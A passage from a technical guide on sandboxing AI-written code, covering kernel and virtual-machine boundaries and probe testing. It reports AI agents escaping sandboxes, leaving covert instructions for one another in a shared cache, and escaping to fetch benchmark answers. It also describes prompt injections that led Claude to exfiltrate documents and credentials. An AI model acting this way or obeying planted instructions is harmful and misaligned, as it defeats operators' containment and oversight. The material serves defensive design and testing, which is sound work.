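A program that passes the checks can still do damage with the permissions it has. Eisenach and colleagues note that an agent able to read a key can copy it into a file that it is allowed to publish. The checks also don't test whether a program gives correct answers. A program receives its tokens anew each time it runs, so its access can grow later. If a person allows the agent to contact more websites, a program that declared network use can contact them too, even though nobody has reviewed it for that purpose.

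The proofs cover individual checks, not the whole system. No proof rules out a malicious program affecting the computer while L3M is loading it. L3M also relies on Lean's software, the Linux kernel and several other programs. If a person allows an agent to use an unrestricted command line, the file and network limits don't apply there.

The restrictions also reduce how much an agent gets done. Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 command-line tasks. With a command line and no review, L3M solved 41.7% of them. With only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance, it solved 27.0%, and successful attempts fell from 34 to 18. Letting the agent write its own checked programs accounted for about one solved task. Claude Code, with all its permission checks off, solved 59.5%. L3M was an untuned first version, so part of the gap between its results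 and Claude Code's probably has other causes.

A builder whose extensions are in Python can't copy these checks, because Python can't reliably confine code from inside the language. The builder can still require every extension to declare its rights, but the boundary around the extension's process has to enforce that declaration, both in the trial and on every later run.

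## When a process is not enough: choosing a stronger boundary

Separate accounts, control groups and disk quotas all depend on the host's kernel to enforce them. A program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call, to open a file, send data or start another program. Linux has more than 300 kinds of system call, and an ordinary child process may attempt nearly all of them. If the kernel code that handles one of them has a flaw, a candidate could use the flaw to get past the account permissions, because the same kernel checks those permissions. Stronger boundaries either reduce the requests that reach the host's kernel or have something else handle them.

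| Boundary | What enforces it | What it adds to a plain child process | What it still shares with the host | Main compatibility cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted interpreter | The interpreter | A small language with no access to files or the network unless the builder adds it | The interpreter's process and the kernel | Only part of the language works |
| WebAssembly | The WebAssembly runtime | A closed block of memory and a fixed list of outside functions | The runtime's process and the kernel | Programs and packages need a special build |
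| Landlock and seccomp | The host's kernel | Lists of permitted files and permitted system calls | The kernel, though the candidate can reach less of it | Someone has to work out what each program needs |
| Container | The host's kernel | A separate view of files, processes and network | The kernel | Few programs fail, but mistakes in the set-up are easy |
| gVisor | A program that stands in for the kernel | Most system calls never reach the host's kernel | A small part of the kernel | Some programs fail or run slowly |
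| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor | A kernel of its own | The hypervisor, virtual devices and hardware | The host must support virtualisation |

### Restricted interpreters and WebAssembly

Stinner's pysandbox tried to remove dangerous features from the standard Python interpreter. A builder can also start from a small language and add only what the candidates need. Monty, from the software company Pydantic, is an interpreter for a subset of Python. Willison (2026), a software developer who has tried many sandboxes, had Claude Code examine a recent version and found that its limits on running time, memory and recursion appeared to work. This checked the advertised settings but was not a search for security flaws. However, a log parser won't run in Monty if it uses a feature outside the subset.

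WebAssembly is an instruction format for a simulated machine, originally designed for web browsers. The runtime, the program that executes these instructions, gives the code a block of memory and keeps every read and write inside it. The code can't make system calls and can only call functions the runtime gives it, so it can't open files unless the runtime provides a function for that. A WebAssembly program therefore starts with no ambient authority.

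To run Python this way, a builder compiles an interpreter to WebAssembly and runs the candidate in it. A memory error in the interpreter then damages only its assigned block of memory, which removes the weakness that defeated pysandbox. Willison has released an early package that does this with MicroPython, a compact version of Python, and wrote that GPT-5.5 had so far failed to break out. This is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, because it comes from one developer's informal attempts with a model that is no longer among the strongest.

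Compatibility is again the difficulty, because MicroPython lacks much of the standard library and any package with compiled parts needs its own WebAssembly build. The runtime can also have flaws. A candidate that exploited one would get the rights of the process hosting the runtime, so that process still needs a separate account and other restrictions.

A specialised runtime also needs people to maintain it. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, lets users choose which files and network hosts a script can access. In October 2026 the internet company Cloudflare acquired Deno, and Willison reports that the team will end development after one more year of monthly security updates. Anyone who uses Deno as a boundary for trial runs will need to find a replacement, or someone to take over the code, by then.

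### Landlock and seccomp

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up access to files. A trusted launcher lists the folders a candidate may use and what it may do in each, such as reading or writing, and the kernel blocks everything else. The candidate can't lift the restriction, which also applies to any process it starts. Landlock works in addition to account permissions and needs no administrator rights. It would also protect files that every account may read, which a separate account leaves exposed.

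On newer kernels, Landlock can also restrict network connections by port number. This control is coarse because nearly all websites use the same port. The first version of these rules also covered only TCP traffic, which most name lookups don't use. For log parsers, blocking the network completely is simpler.

Seccomp filters system calls. The launcher gives the kernel a short set of rules, and the kernel checks each call's number and numeric values against them before carrying it out. If the rules forbid a call, the kernel can return an error or end the process. A filter can block all new processes or network connections. But it cannot permit one file and forbid another, because a file's name is in the program's memory, which the filter cannot read. Landlock can restrict access to particular files, so the two are usually combined.

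As with environment variables, a seccomp filter for untrusted code should list the system calls it allows rather than those it blocks, because Linux adds new calls over time and a blocklist would miss them.

Like a separate account, Landlock does not revoke access to files that are already open, so the launcher still has to close them first. The launcher also has to check which Landlock features the kernel supports, and it should refuse to run an untrusted candidate if a feature it needs is missing (fail closed). Many programs simply use whatever features are available, which is reasonable for a program like a photo viewer.

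Landlock and seccomp add very little to a process's start-up time or memory use, but the process still uses the host's kernel. A log parser, for example, must be able to read a file, so it could still exploit a flaw in the kernel's file-reading code.

### Containers and gVisor

Programs such as Docker build containers from several Linux kernel features, above all namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource. With a file namespace, the candidate sees only the folders the builder prepared for it, so it has no path to the engineer's home directory. With a process namespace, it can't see or stop the controller. Container software usually adds control groups, a seccomp filter and a reduced set of administrator rights.

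Containers are popular partly because they run ordinary programs unchanged. The builder can install any packages in the image. This flexibility also makes containers easy to weaken, because every host folder, socket or extra privilege that someone adds for convenience is an opening in the boundary. In tests described in Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026), language models escaped from containers with well-known configuration mistakes when researchers asked them to, but did not solve the scenarios that required breaking the kernel.

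By default, Docker also treats the administrator inside a container as the same account as the administrator on the host, though with fewer rights. A user namespace instead maps the container's administrator to an ordinary account on the host. For trial runs, the candidate should also run as an ordinary user inside the container.

A container's system calls go straight to the host's kernel, whereas gVisor handles most system calls itself. It is an ordinary program that reimplements a large part of Linux and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. To exploit the host's kernel, a candidate would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor, and then another in the few calls that gVisor is allowed to make.

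This extra step mainly slows programs that make many system calls, for example by opening thousands of small files, and hardly affects programs that mostly compute. A parser that reads one large log should slow down only a little. gVisor doesn't support every Linux feature, so some programs fail under it.

### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The hypervisor, the software that runs it, uses processor features to keep the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's. If a log parser exploits a kernel flaw and takes complete control of its virtual machine, it gains access only to what is inside, which is the parser itself and one sample log. To reach the host, it also needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in a virtual device, such as the simulated disk or network card.

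General-purpose virtual machine software simulates many devices, because its users expect to run any operating system with a screen, sound and printers. Firecracker, developed by AWS, simulates only the few devices a server program needs, which leaves less code for a candidate to attack.

A small virtual machine can run Linux programs unchanged, but the host has to support virtualization. When Willison asked Claude Code to test one such product in Anthropic's cloud environment, the product couldn't start. The environment was a Firecracker virtual machine that did not expose the processor features a second virtual machine inside it needs. GitHub's test machines offered those features, so the tests ran there. A company that rents its host should check for them before it designs around virtual machines.

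If the candidate returns its table on a virtual disk that the host then mounts, the host's kernel has to interpret a file system that the candidate may have damaged on purpose. A narrow message channel with a length limit avoids this and lets the controller treat the result like output from any other child process.

### What the boundaries cost in the example

Published comparisons often describe overhead only in general terms. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, for example, calls the built-in operating-system sandbox "low-latency" and lists container start-up and a full virtual machine boot as the overheads of the other two designs, but gives no times or memory sizes. These depend on the machine, the image and the settings, so a builder has to measure them on the intended host.

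For the log-parsing company, each extra second of start-up adds 500 / 8 = 62.5 seconds to the night's work, so a boundary that took five seconds to start would add only a little over five minutes. If each virtual machine needed 256 MiB for its own kernel and services, the eight places would use 2 GiB more, and the host has room for that.

Start-up time is a poor reason to choose a weaker boundary for overnight trials. It matters more for an interactive coding assistant, which may start hundreds of short commands while someone waits for each one.

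### The isolated worker in Evolution Under Fire

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, describe a complete design based on Landlock and seccomp. They had a model write harnesses that make agents better at resisting planted instructions. On a benchmark called AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in 282 of 560 cases with the initial harness and in 17 with the selected one. Each candidate was a whole harness in Python, and a full test meant running it on several hundred cases, each time in a new process. The procedure works as follows:

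1. The model submits a list of files to write or delete. The controller applies the changes to a copy of the parent version, so the model never edits the stored files directly.
2. The controller checks the resulting package. It may contain at most 128 files and 64 folders, with no file over 1 MiB and a total of at most 4 MiB. The controller rejects links, special files, paths that lead out of the package, version-control data and compiled Python files.
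3. It makes the accepted package read-only.
4. For each test case, a separate worker process applies the Landlock and seccomp restrictions and only then loads the candidate. The worker has no credentials or network access and cannot start processes or threads. It can read only the package and Python's standard library.
5. When the candidate needs the language model, it sends the controller a message. The controller makes the call, checks which tools the model selected and deducts the call from a budget of 16 for that case.
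6. If the candidate decides to use a tool, it returns a description of the tool call, and the benchmark program carries it out. The candidate never receives the tool's code or direct access to the test environment.

All of a candidate's model calls come out of the same budget. A candidate that made a planning call, a main call and a checking call at every step could complete five steps, with one call left over.

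| Measure | Threat it deals with |
|---|---|
| Limits on the size and number of files | A package that fills the disk or overloads the checks |
| No links, special files or outside paths | A file in the package that leads the controller to a file elsewhere |
| No compiled Python files | Code that does not match the source that the controller checked |
| No version-control data | Old answers in the history, and commands that a trusted program might run later |
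| Read-only package | A candidate that changes itself or leaves data for the next case |
| Reading only the package and the standard library | Access to keys, test answers and other candidates |
| No new processes or threads | Runaway copies, and helpers that outlive the trial |
| No credentials or network | Use of outside services, and sending data out |
| Model calls through the controller | Theft of the provider's key, and unlimited spending |
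| Tool calls through the benchmark program | Tampering with the test environment |

The design works because these candidates only receive and return messages, so they need no other programs. Many useful extensions need more and would fail in the worker. A tool that runs a project's tests has to start other processes, and one that searches a repository may need Git. Packages for numerical work often contain compiled code, start threads and take up far more than 4 MiB.

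A builder can relax individual rules, for example by putting approved packages in a second read-only folder or using a control group to allow a few threads instead of none. Each change gives the candidate access to more of the kernel, so it's better to keep a separate, looser configuration for the tools that need it than to loosen the rules for every log parser.

The description of the worker gives no figures for its memory or processor time. Anyone who copies the design should add the limits described earlier, because a candidate can still loop forever or reserve too much memory in a single thread. Wang and colleagues also describe no attempts to break out of the worker, so the reason to trust it is that its mechanisms are sound in principle, although it still shares the host's kernel.

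### What builders use

Builders of coding agents seem to have settled on similar kinds of isolation. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents in 12 respects. Execution isolation was one area where the designs converged, which Rombaut attributes to outside constraints. In areas without such constraints, such as how an agent stores its state, the designs differed widely. The sample was not exhaustive and left out Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it only in compiled form. Agreement among projects doesn't show that their choice is secure, since they may have copied one another or adapted to the same benchmarks.

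Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of three products. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last for one session. Claude Code works on the user's machine, inside a sandbox provided by the operating system. Claude Cowork, a desktop product for office work, runs code in a full virtual machine because Anthropic does not expect Cowork's users to judge whether a command is dangerous.

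Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each risky action. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic noticed that they paid less attention as the requests piled up. Adding a sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%. The sandbox allows writing only in the workspace and denies network access by default, but it allows reading, which would be too permissive for a trial run on a machine that stores keys.

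In the first version of Cowork, the agent program ran inside the virtual machine with the code it wrote, so the whole product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent program outside and ran only the code inside, which it says reduced security only slightly. Willison calls this division the external sandbox pattern, and in November 2026 he and the AI research lab Prime Radiant released three sandbox servers that follow it. A trial run separates the controller from the candidate in the same way.

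Anthropic reports that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors have been dependable, but that a proxy it built itself failed. The proxy let Cowork contact Anthropic's service, which the product needs. Instructions planted in a file got Claude to upload the user's documents to that service with an attacker's key, which put them in the attacker's account. The proxy now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token. Anthropic concludes that builders should be wary of custom components, since attackers have had years to test the standard ones. The account includes enough of Anthropic's own mistakes to be useful, although the company has an interest in describing its products as safe.

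The environment needs limits even if the model is well trained. In one exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a harmful prompt into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude read a file of cloud credentials and sent its contents to an outside address. The instruction appeared to come from the user, so the model had no reason to treat it as an attack. Limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the theft whether or not the model recognized it.

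Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Companies' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and Anthropic offers them event logs only afterwards, which don't replace live monitoring. A controller for trial runs should therefore keep its own record of when each machine started, how it ended and what it sent out.

### Is good configuration enough?

Several people with security experience think the incidents of 2026 were failures of ordinary care. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tested models' hacking abilities, argues that the industry knew such breakouts were possible but did not take basic precautions. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, believes that an open model from 2025 with a suitable harness could have done the same in most networks. In this view, the quality of the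 sandbox was the surprising part of OpenAI's July incident.

Details of the incidents support this. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team saw an agent posting to an unauthorised message board in late May and did nothing. After the agents' traffic crashed a server in July, OpenAI rebuilt the server without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. Anthropic had told Claude that its test environment had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a partner it did, so Claude could reach the internet without any sandbox failing.

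The chief executive of Coder, which sells software for running development environments, makes a similar case in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. He argues that the real problem is telling good sandboxes from bad ones, and recommends a public scale that rates protections from 0 to 4. A protection that a program can ignore, such as a proxy setting in an environment variable, gets a 1. Namespaces, Landlock and seccomp get a 3 because the kernel enforces them and the program can't undo them. The scale is useful for finding weak protections, but a 3 doesn't mean the kernel has no flaws. Coder's business benefits if buyers compare sandboxes.

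Others doubt that careful configuration is enough once models can find flaws themselves. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) says that a virtual machine won't contain an agent. He quotes tests by the security company Trail of Bits with GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much code open to attack and that even a harmless feature like a display adds more. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) adds that Firecracker provided some containment but weaknesses remained, and favours exposing little code and patching rapidly. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens argues for new kinds of software and hardware that make escapes harder.

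The July incident also supports this side. According to Green, the agents' only permitted outside connection was to a server that supplied software packages, and they escaped through previously unknown flaws in it. Green adds that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in the shared package cache, which changed what the recipients did. This would have worked even if each sandbox had been correctly isolated from the others. The problem is not confined to the most closely guarded models. The industry group Coalition for Secure AI reports that Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, escaped a test sandbox in August 2026 to fetch benchmark answers.

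AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes a middle position, arguing that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident but will keep working as agents become more capable only if companies invest in improving them. This seems the best reading of the evidence. The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic show that basic mistakes are common, even at companies with large security teams. The Trail of Bits tests show that a standard virtual machine can fail against a strong model, but they don't show that every boundary is equally weak.

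Even a perfect boundary does not stop trusted programs from later acting on what a candidate wrote. In SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, a security researcher describes seven cases in which restricted coding agents escaped through trusted software that acted on their output. Anthropic had a similar problem when Claude Code read a project's settings, and could run commands in them, before asking the user whether to trust the project.

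A live agent also has an advantage over a log parser, because it can try something, read the error and try something else within minutes. The parser is a fixed program that runs for 30 seconds with no model inside it. But the loop restores part of this advantage, because the model receives the results of earlier candidates and writes hundreds of new ones each night. The controller can reduce the advantage by returning only the score and a short, fixed set of error types. It can also set aside any candidate that attempts a forbidden action, so that its results don't guide the next round.

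### A choice for the log parsers

The choice depends on what the candidates need and on what the machine holds. For coding agents, NVIDIA considers limits on network traffic and on writing outside the workspace mandatory, and recommends a separate kernel. A worker under Landlock and seccomp is a reasonable boundary for an engineer who watches a few trials on a machine that holds nothing valuable. The log-parsing company should add a separate kernel, because its trials run unattended on a host with a key and a repository.

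A suitable set-up would be:

1. The company moves the key and the repository to another machine.
2. The controller starts a new Firecracker virtual machine for each trial, with no network card, and deletes it afterwards.
3. Inside the machine, the parser runs in a worker like the one Wang and colleagues describe, under an ordinary account. It can read the sample log and return its table through a message channel.
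4. On the host, each virtual machine runs under its own account and in its own control group.
5. The company installs security updates promptly for both kernels and for Firecracker. If it learns of a serious flaw before there is a fix, it stops the nightly runs until it has one.

The worker's restrictions still matter inside the virtual machine because they make it harder for a parser to attack the inner kernel, which it would normally have to control before it could attack the hypervisor. Both layers use standard parts, so the company only has to write and review the launcher and the message channel itself.

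If the rented host can't run virtual machines, the company can rent a second machine that has no secrets, no role, and no access to internal services, and run the trials there under gVisor. The cloud provider's hypervisor separates that machine from the rest of the company's systems, although trials on the same machine still share a kernel.

WebAssembly would be a good alternative if the parsers need only basic text processing. The company could find out by running its existing parsers in a WebAssembly build of Python and counting how many fail. Tools that have to run test suites or other programs would get their own virtual machine image, with a process limit replacing the worker's ban on new processes.

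## Testing the isolation with programs that misbehave on purpose

A nightly run looks normal even if one of the protections around the log parsers is missing, because a well-behaved parser never attempts anything that protection would block. To test a protection, the builder can run a probe, a harmless program that attempts a forbidden action, and see whether anything stops it.

### Why a configuration file is not evidence

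A sandbox can be enabled in a configuration file and still not be running. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox needs two extra packages on Linux. If either is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default, though users can set it to exit instead. Recent versions of Ubuntu also have a security policy that stops one of the packages from working, so the same configuration file can give different results on two machines.

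One setting can also override another. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could allow Claude Code to retry blocked commands outside the sandbox even if the user's own settings forbade it.

Sometimes the sandbox software has a bug. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute's list of known flaws, describes one in Anthropic's sandbox software. Before version 0.0.16, it didn't properly enforce its network limits if the list of allowed sites was empty, which is how a builder would block everything. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker's sandboxes, which did not apply the list of allowed sites to name lookups, so a program could still send data out through those lookups.

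A product may also switch off a protection that its users expect. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examines five sandbox products with their default settings. One of them, Daytona, starts its Docker containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual system-call filter. A builder who had read only Docker's documentation would assume the filter was active.

### The same launch path

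A probe has to start as a candidate does, through the same controller and launcher, under the same account and from the same image. The easiest way is to submit it to the controller as if it were a candidate. An engineer who logs in to the trial machine and types the forbidden command tests only what the engineer's own account can do. Anthropic similarly warns that commands a user types at Claude Code's prompt usually run outside the sandbox, so the user has to ask Claude to run the test.

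*Parallax* (2026) describes an agent system that tests its sandbox at every start. Before the first call to a language model, the sandboxed process tries to write a file on the host, read a known host file, connect to an unauthorised address and inspect the trusted process that carries out its actions. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start.

### SandboxEval and Dyff

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of 51 tests for systems that run untrusted code while evaluating language models. The paper applies them to Dyff, an open-source evaluation platform that runs analysis code uploaded by its users.

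Dyff runs on Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, and puts each untrusted program in its own container under gVisor. The program runs as an ordinary user, with resource limits and a timeout. It receives its data as read-only copies, and a network rule blocks all traffic except to a few internal addresses that Kubernetes needs.

| Group | Tests | Examples | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|---|
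| System information | 10 | Memory, running processes, environment variables | Seven accessed; sensors, other users and other processes denied |
| Directories | 6 | List everything under the root directory | Accessed |
| File metadata | 3 | Find owners and permissions | Accessed |
| File structure | 7 | Create, move or delete a file | Changes possible only in `/tmp` and `/proc` |
| File contents | 6 | Read, write or run a file | Many system folders readable; writing only in `/tmp` and `/proc` |
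| File privileges | 4 | Change a file's owner or permissions | Denied in the system folders |
| Outside communication | 8 | Look up a name, send an email, upload to cloud storage | Denied |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Fill the disk, gain administrator rights, shut down the machine | Denied |

Most of what the tests could read belonged to the container and would give little help in reaching the host. The exception was the environment variables, which included keys, IP addresses and file fingerprints. This finding prompted a review of whether the container needed them. Rabin and colleagues don't say what the keys gave access to. With the network closed, a program could have leaked the keys only through its result.

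Rabin and colleagues assumed Dyff might be badly misconfigured, so they designed most of the tests to avoid real damage. Tests that only read information ran as written. To test whether a program could alter a file, they checked whether it had write access. They used stand-ins for outside communication and dangerous operations. If the network is blocked, for example, a web request will probably fail too. They caution that a stand-in indicates a risk but doesn't prove what the real action would do. The disk test, for instance, counts as denied even though programs could write to `/tmp`, so a builder would still have to check that a size limit applies there.

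Each test ends with one of three verdicts. "Accessed" means the code ran and returned what it was meant to find. "Denied" means the test hit a permission error or otherwise failed to return the expected result, so a broken test can count as denied. "Unknown" means nobody could tell whether the code got access.

A comparison with a research laptop partly makes up for this. All the tests of outside communication succeeded on the laptop, as did the tests that force a restart or shutdown. This shows that the tests work when nothing blocks them, so their failure on Dyff is better evidence that its isolation works. The comparison also shows how exposed researchers are when they run generated code on an ordinary laptop.

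Rabin and colleagues wrote the tests by hand after trying to generate them with three Code Llama models. On average, only about 16% of the models' answers were valid Python, or 40% after explanatory text was removed, and most of the valid ones still needed repairs. Current models would do far better than these, which date from 2023, but someone would still have to check that each generated test attempts what it is supposed to.

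The suite assumes Linux and Python, and Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that its 51 scenarios don't cover every attack. They report results for only one Dyff installation.

### Suites from 2026

In a later test suite, Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 read-only probes in each of five sandbox products on one host. Each probe compared a value inside the sandbox with the host's own value to check whether a program could learn about the real machine. Two products based on small virtual machines leaked nothing, and a third leaked the processor's model name. gVisor leaked two details and Daytona leaked ten, including the serial numbers of the host's disks. None of these details is a credential, but they can help an attacker identify the machine.

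Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how well twelve coding agents work under strict security rules, so they had to be sure that the rules were active. They run three kinds of probe in every sandbox before the agent starts:

- Direct probes attempt each forbidden action.
- Adversarial probes attempt it by a less obvious route, such as through a child process.
- Enablement probes check that permitted actions still work.

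If a required probe fails, they discard the attempt and start again in a fresh sandbox. They also delete the probes' working files and check that the files are gone.

SandboxEval has no equivalent of the enablement probes, which catch a sandbox that is too strict or broken. A sandbox in which nothing works would pass every test of a forbidden action. Strict rules do break legitimate programs, and only 50 of the benchmark's 89 reference solutions worked unchanged under the strictest rules. The file restrictions in those rules limit writing but not reading, so a builder who copies them still needs to add protection for keys and probes to test it.

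### Eight probes for the log parsers

The table lists a few probes for the log-parsing company. Each one stops on its own, so it does little harm if the protection is missing.

| Threat | Action attempted | Harmless form | Expected result | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource abuse | Use too much memory | Fill memory in small steps and stop at 5 GiB | The probe ends before it reaches 5 GiB | No effective memory limit applies |
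| Resource abuse | Run too long | Sleep for 40 seconds | The controller ends the trial after 30 seconds | The controller's time limit doesn't work |
| Resource abuse | Flood the output | Print 2 MiB | The controller ends the trial at 1 MiB | One parser could fill the controller's memory |
| Credential access | Read a saved key | Open a file with a false key outside the permitted folders | Permission error | The file restrictions are missing or too loose |
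| Credential access | Read inherited secrets | Return all environment variables | Only the values on the allowed list | The launcher passes on its own environment |
| Credential access | Send data out | Contact the company's test server by IP address, and look up a name in the company's own domain | Both fail, and neither server records anything | The trial has a way to the network |
| Lasting side effects | Leave a file | Write a marker file in the working folder, and try to write one among the approved packages | The kernel refuses the second, and the next trial finds neither | The controller reuses workspaces, or the base is writable |
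| Lasting side effects | Leave a process | Start a helper that would end by itself after 60 seconds | The kernel refuses to start it | The ban on new processes is missing |

The network probe makes two attempts because, as Docker's flaw shows, software can block connections and still allow name lookups.

The company also needs an enablement probe. A parser that it already trusts should read the sample log and return the correct table.

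Each of the eight places has its own account and control group, so the set has to run in all of them. Each place needs ten runs, including the trusted parser and a second run to look for the marker file. The runs take at most five minutes if all the places run at once and the time limit works. If the memory limit were missing everywhere, the eight memory probes would use 40 GiB in total, which the host has free.

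### False keys and marker files

A false key looks like a real one but gives access to nothing. The company can put one inside the virtual machine, in a file that the parser must not open, and another in the environment of the launcher that starts the parser. Each key needs its own random value so that, if one turns up in a result, the controller can match it to the place it came from.

The false keys can stay in place during real trials. A log parser has no reason to open the file that holds them, so an engineer should investigate even a single match. But the controller finds a key only if the candidate returns it in a recognisable form, so it misses a candidate that encodes the key, or reads it and does nothing with it. To detect reads, the company can have the virtual machine's kernel record every attempt to open the file. It can also create the false key with its cloud provider, give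 it no rights, and set an alert for any attempt to use it.

One probe writes a marker file containing random text that exists nowhere else. The controller then ends the trial, and a second probe searches for the text in the next trial at the same place. Between the two probes, the controller checks from the host that the base image's fingerprint hasn't changed.

The check needs to run from the host because a candidate may have tampered with the tools inside the sandbox. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training environment in which agents have administrator rights inside a gVisor sandbox. Such an agent could replace the search tools with versions that hide its changes. Fingerprinting the tools doesn't help if the fingerprinting program is in the same sandbox.

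The company should also check that the marker test can fail, by running both probes in the same virtual machine. The second probe should then find the file.

### How results mislead

A probe run from an administrator account can read files that a candidate can't, which causes a false alarm, while a probe run from an account with fewer rights than the trial account gives false reassurance. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran into a related problem with two products. The program inside the sandbox had full administrator rights, but so did the test program on the host. They couldn't learn anything about the sandbox from the matching values, so they recorded the result as inconclusive.

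If a probe makes its web request with a tool that isn't installed in the image, the request fails even on an open network, and the failure can look like a denial. The probe should therefore use the interpreter's own functions and report the exact error. In the set-up used by Davidovich and colleagues, writing to a protected folder produces the system's "read-only" error, so a "file not found" error would suggest a faulty test. The company should also run every probe once in an unprotected virtual machine that contains nothing valuable, where the forbidden actions should succeed.

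When isolation has several layers, the first can hide a gap in the next. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), which combines a Docker container with a guard that checks an agent's actions, notes that a refusal labelled as coming from the sandbox doesn't necessarily mean the container blocked anything. In the log-parsing example, the machine has no network card, but the system-call filter blocks network connections before that matters. If someone later added a card by mistake, the probe would still report a denial. The company should therefore run the network probe a second time in an otherwise identical machine with the filter switched off.

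In the same system, data may also leave by another route. When the guard permits a connection that the container would block, the harness makes the connection itself. A probe inside the container can't test the guard's decision, so every operation a broker offers needs its own probe.

It is easy to count "unknown" as a pass because nothing bad seems to have happened. If the company's test server was down, for instance, it would have recorded no connection whether or not the trial had network access. Andronchik and Lokhmakov count an inconclusive result as neither a pass nor a failure. *RecreationWorld* likewise states that its measures on Android do not establish hard network isolation. On Linux, probes to public internet addresses confirm that the environment is cut off, but the Android version has no such confirmation of its traffic filter.

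Leftovers from earlier runs can also change a result. One of Andronchik and Lokhmakov's probes compared the list of disks inside a Daytona container with the host's list. In one run the lists differed only because earlier activity had left a virtual disk attached to the host, so the result wrongly suggested that the container had its own list. In a later run without that disk, the lists matched and the probe reported a leak that the earlier run had missed.

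A test result applies only to the component versions used in the test. Before version 2.1.260 of Claude Code, its strict mode also sandboxed commands that users typed themselves, so an engineer could test the sandbox by typing a command. Since that update, the same test usually runs outside the sandbox. The company should store the version of every component with the results, and run the probes again after any change to the kernels, Firecracker, the base image or the launcher. It should also run them each night before the first candidate, because a restart can remove settings even without an update.

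### What probes cannot find

Probes test for gaps that somebody has thought of. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) says its probes test whether a control works at the most basic level, not how well it works. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that passing a finite set of tests cannot establish security against arbitrary attacks.

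The file probe, for example, makes an ordinary request for a forbidden file and checks that the kernel refuses it. If the kernel has a flaw that only a malformed request triggers, the probe will pass even though a candidate program could take over the machine. The probe can miss even publicly known flaws this way, so the company also has to check its software versions against published security warnings.

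Keeping the probes harmless also limits what testers can learn from them. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that one product let ordinary programs in the sandbox use the processor's virtualisation features, which exposes more kernel code to attack. They confirmed this with three read-only queries and deliberately stopped before creating a virtual machine, so they know that a program can reach the feature but not whether it could use it to break out.

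Software with no published vulnerabilities still needs testing. The software behind another of the five products has none, but its developers don't use fuzzing (testing with streams of random input) and no academic study has examined it, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat its security as unmeasured. Looking for unknown flaws requires fuzzing or specialists who try to break the boundary, and a small company will mostly depend on the developers of its boundary software for both.

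## Isolation requirements as a condition for automated authoring

An engineer who reads each candidate can reject dangerous code before it runs. In automated authoring nobody does this, so the isolation boundary is the first thing that can stop a harmful candidate. The log-parsing company therefore has to decide which protections must work before its harness may write and run parsers unattended.

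### What a reader changes

Having an engineer read candidates before they run removes some harmful ones, but it also limits how many run. If an engineer needs two minutes for each parser, reading a night's 500 parsers would take almost 17 hours, so a company that insisted on reading them all might try only 20 a day.

The table assumes, as at the start, that one candidate in a thousand would do harm if it could. If p is the share of candidates that are harmful and run, and the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one harmful candidate runs among n candidates is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

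| Mode | Candidates per day | Harmful share among those that run | Chance of at least one that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer reads each one and notices nine harmful ones in ten | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| An engineer reads each one and notices half of the harmful ones | 20 | 1 in 2,000 | 1% |
| Nobody reads them | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| Nobody reads them | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 39% |

Losing the better reader raises the chance tenfold, and going from 20 candidates to 500 raises it about another twentyfold. These figures are invented, but testing more candidates would raise the chance at any low rate.

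The calculation counts candidates that would do harm if nothing stopped them. The boundary determines whether they succeed, and a gap in it affects every trial. If the launcher omits the memory limit, all 500 candidates run without one. An instruction planted in a sample log can affect every parser the model writes after reading that log. The candidates are then no longer independent, and the share of harmful ones that night could be far above one in a thousand.

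*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) traces the danger of such agents to four properties that are each manageable separately. The agents take in untrusted content, continue tasks on their own, accept extensions, and often have access to files and credentials. The paper is a design argument without experiments, but it fits the example well. The company wants the first three properties because its harness has to study real logs and write new tools overnight, but it can remove most of the access to files and credentials.

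### Why a clean record is not enough

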